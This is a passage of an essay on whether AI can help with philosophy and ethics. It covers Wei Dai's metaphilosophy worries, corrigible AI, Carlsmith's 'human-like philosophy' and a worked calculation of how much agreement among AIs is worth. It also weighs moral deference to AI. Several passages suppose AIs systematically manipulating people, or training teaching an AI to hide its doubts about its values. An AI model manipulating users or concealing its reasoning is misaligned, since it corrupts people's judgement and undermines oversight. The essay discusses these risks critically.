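- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives and before people settle space, and spends thousands or even millions of years thinking.
- AIs are *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction from their users. Enough users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe until someone solves the problems.

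Dai thinks each of these approaches could easily go wrong, because people are easily led astray, compete with one another and find it hard to coordinate. One commenter replied that claims to have listed all the possibilities usually show a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed only the ways people had thought of, and that we learn something about a problem if every plausible approach looks difficult. Another commenter asked whether a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed that people might be lucky like that, but didn't want to rely on it.

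The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AIs, which he and Dai discuss at length in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. Dai worried that such an AI would have to ask its users many questions, and that these could change the users' values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and its users had worked out what counts as corrupting someone's values.

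Dai replied that working this out is itself a philosophical problem. In his view, if people haven't made much progress on such problems by the time AI reaches human level, AI may not help much with them, although it will speed up technology. Shah thought AI might instead narrow the gap between philosophical and technological progress, because people are only just capable of philosophy and so AI has more room to improve on them there. But he described the intuitions behind this as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

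In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai estimates from the history of fields like metaethics that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades. He hopes for a method of reflecting on values that eventually convinces everyone. But agreement would be a doubtful test of such a method once AIs became very persuasive, since everyone might accept it because a superintelligence had argued for it rather than because it was right.

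One commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested that there might be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. He thought people reason badly in long chains of abstract argument unless they keep checking their conclusions against the world, and said he had learned more from building a company than from thinking. Ines might likewise learn a lot by working in a prison for a month, but it is less clear that this could correct a mistake about whether anyone deserves to be there.

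Dai accepts that there may be no right way to do philosophy, and wishes more people would study the possibility.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

Carlsmith's proposal allows for this possibility. He wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He works at the AI company Anthropic, but the views are his own.

Carlsmith thinks an important use of philosophy is to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone with ordinary moral views may wonder whether it is all right to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend her views to this case, but she can still care about extending them in her own way rather than another. On this view, teaching an AI ethics may be more like bringing up a child in a particular culture than like teaching physics. Carlsmith leaves open whether human-like philosophy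 is also correct in some deeper sense.

He separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligence would presumably know how people would extend their concepts, so he worries more that it would reason in some other way despite knowing this. Developers could train AIs on good examples, preferably of people applying a principle to a real situation instead of arguing about it in a journal. They could also study how AIs change their views when they have time to reflect.

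He is most concerned about manipulation. He thinks it could be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, but nobody has a good account of where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins. An AI can't always ask people for their judgement, because the situation may be too complicated for them to understand or there may be no time. Sometimes asking would influence the answer. Suppose Ines would condemn prison if the AI began with the story of a prisoner's daughter, but would defend it if the AI began with the story of a burglary victim. The AI would have to choose how to begin, knowing that its choice would affect her answer.

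Under Carlsmith's aim, Ines would ask whether she would accept the AI's verdict on prison after enough good reflection, rather than whether it is true independently of her. A superintelligence might predict her answer very well, but she couldn't easily check the prediction. Her answer might also depend on how she reflected, and other people might reach different answers. Carlsmith compares "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whose values an AI should serve, and doesn't try to settle either. A moral realist would add that people could endorse something on reflection and still be wrong.

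He also thinks people can leave most of these problems for later, as long as they take the next few steps well. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Developers could first build AIs that avoid such things, and then use them to help with harder questions. Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable, and people make them all the time. But he thinks people can't put off dealing with manipulation, because they will be exposed to it as soon as they start working with very capable AIs.

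#### Leaving metaethics to an AI that does what people intend

Some people go further and argue that nobody needs to solve metaethics before building a superintelligence, provided it does what its user intends. Suppose Ines tells such an AI to do what is right. If asked, she would say that "right" might include things she hasn't thought of, but that it would not come to mean "good for Ines" if power corrupted her. An AI that understood her intention would take both answers into account, and could do the remaining philosophy for her.

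This shifts much of the problem to the choice of user. A selfish minister would intend something else, and a well-meaning one might give the instruction after other AIs had persuaded her of something foolish. The AI would still need to be good at philosophy, because it could try to find out what Ines meant by "right" and fail.

Training an AI to serve people might make it worse at philosophy. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about it. An AI that takes moral realism seriously can't be certain it should do what people want, because they may want something wrong. Training that rewards unwavering service could therefore teach an AI to deny that there are moral truths, to avoid questioning its own values, or to hide its doubts. If the AI told Ines that morality is only a matter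 of what people prefer, she couldn't tell whether it had concluded this by reasoning well or because training had penalised the alternative.

One reply to that argument is to divide the work among several systems. The first would do philosophical research without acting on its conclusions, and the others would only follow instructions. Ines could then read the first system's case against prison and decide for herself what to tell the others, though she would still have to judge whether that case was good.

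### When agreement among AIs is evidence

Ines might ask nine more AIs about prison. If all ten condemned it, she would probably feel more confident. Bentham's Bulldog recommends looking for this kind of agreement, both among AIs and among different ways of training them. He would trust them on the subjects where they agree, even if they disagree on others.

How much she learns depends on whether the AIs could all be making the same mistake. Suppose each has an 80% chance of condemning prison if prison is wrong, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The arithmetic is then the same as for the ten people who compared killing a dog with killing a pig, except that Ines may not know whether the ten verdicts are independent. If there is some chance, s, that all ten are repeating one verdict from a shared source, such as a set of books they all learned from, ten condemnations favour the claim that prison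 is wrong by odds of

(0.8s + 0.8¹⁰(1 − s)) / (0.4s + 0.4¹⁰(1 − s)).

If Ines starts with even odds, ten condemnations should affect her opinion as follows:

| Chance that the AIs share a source (s) | Odds that prison is wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 28 to 1 | 97% |
| 10% | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 50% | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 100% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

Asking more AIs loses most of its value if there is even a small suspicion that they share a source. Unanimity is a sign of copying, because ten AIs repeating the same source would always agree, while ten independent AIs rarely would.

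There is good reason to be suspicious when current language models agree on a moral question, because they learn from much of the same public writing and their developers train them in similar ways to be helpful and inoffensive. Disagreement on other subjects wouldn't show that they are independent, since they might disagree where that writing is divided and agree where nearly all of it makes the same mistake.

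If nearly everything the AIs read was written by people who accept prison, they can't have condemned it by repeating the majority view. They could still share some other bias, such as a habit of preferring the gentler option. Ines would learn more from AIs with different training data and developers, especially if each had tried hard to find faults in the others' arguments.

A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested a less demanding kind of agreement. People could build many models of philosophical reasoning, keep improving them, and take actions that most of the models rate as acceptable and not disastrous, even if the models reach different philosophical conclusions. Ines's ten AIs might give different answers about whether prison is wrong but all rate shorter sentences for shoplifters as acceptable.

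Dai answered that this could work but seemed much riskier than other approaches. All the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would think to test because nobody has noticed them yet. He would rather put excellent philosophers and AI researchers in a safe place with no deadline and let them decide how much of the thinking to delegate.

### Taking an AI's word for it

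Suppose the evidence convinces Ines that the AI judges moral questions far better than she does. She has read its argument about prison but can't follow the middle part. She could accept the conclusion anyway, as she would accept a structural engineer's warning about a roof.

Benjamin Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to defer to AIs that are more accurate than human experts, and warns that blind deference could make people rely on systems with biases or hidden errors. Doctors can reduce this risk by comparing an AI's diagnoses with what later happens to patients, but Ines has no comparable record for moral verdicts.

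The philosopher Sarah McGrath has asked why deference seems stranger in ethics than elsewhere. No one would be surprised if a man said he believed a mushroom was poisonous only because an expert had told him, but people would find it odd if he said he saw nothing wrong with eating meat himself but believed it was wrong because a friend had told him. This is a puzzle for moral realists, because if there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others. Part of the explanation may be that people can check whether someone is an expert on mushrooms without relying on that person's opinions, but can't check moral expertise that way.

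The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and work out what to think about similar cases. Hills argues that testimony may give us moral knowledge but doesn't normally give us this understanding.

If Ines closes the prisons only because the AI told her to, she won't know what to say about electronic tags, or about fines that burden the poor far more than the rich. *Dangers of deference* (2022) similarly argues that people who take any opinion from someone else lack the detail that led to it, so they can't act on it effectively or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives.

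The minister could keep asking the AI, and the prisoners might reasonably care more about being released than about whether she understood why. If the AI is right, waiting until she understands could keep thousands of people unjustly imprisoned for years. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values as they reflect on morality, but only once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. His case therefore depends on finding tests that work.

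People could take a position between ignoring the AI and obeying it. *Dangers of deference* mentions treating another person's opinion as a challenge to investigate further. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, William MacAskill favours AIs that help people reflect on their own values and on how their choices affect others, without promoting a particular moral view. Such an AI might ask Ines what she thinks a burglar deserves and why, and point out where her answers conflict. She might reach the AI's conclusion herself, and could then explain it to the voters. But this would be slower, and for some conclusions the argument might be too long for anyone to follow.

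Frequent deference could also weaken people's moral judgement through lack of practice. A child who asked an AI how to settle every quarrel might never learn to notice that her friend was hurt before he said so. This worry is partly a guess, and technology can also improve people's skills. Chess players have learned a great deal from programs that beat them, but they test what they have learned by playing other people, and lose if they have misunderstood it.

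The loss would matter even if the AI's advice were excellent, because nearly every check on the AI relies on human judgement somewhere. Philosophers have to grade the first AIs, and Ines has to decide whether a premise is plausible. If they had all learned their ethics from the same AI, they would tend to find its arguments convincing, and their agreement would add little evidence that it was right. To keep her judgement useful as a check, Ines could write down what she thinks about a case before she reads the AI's answer.
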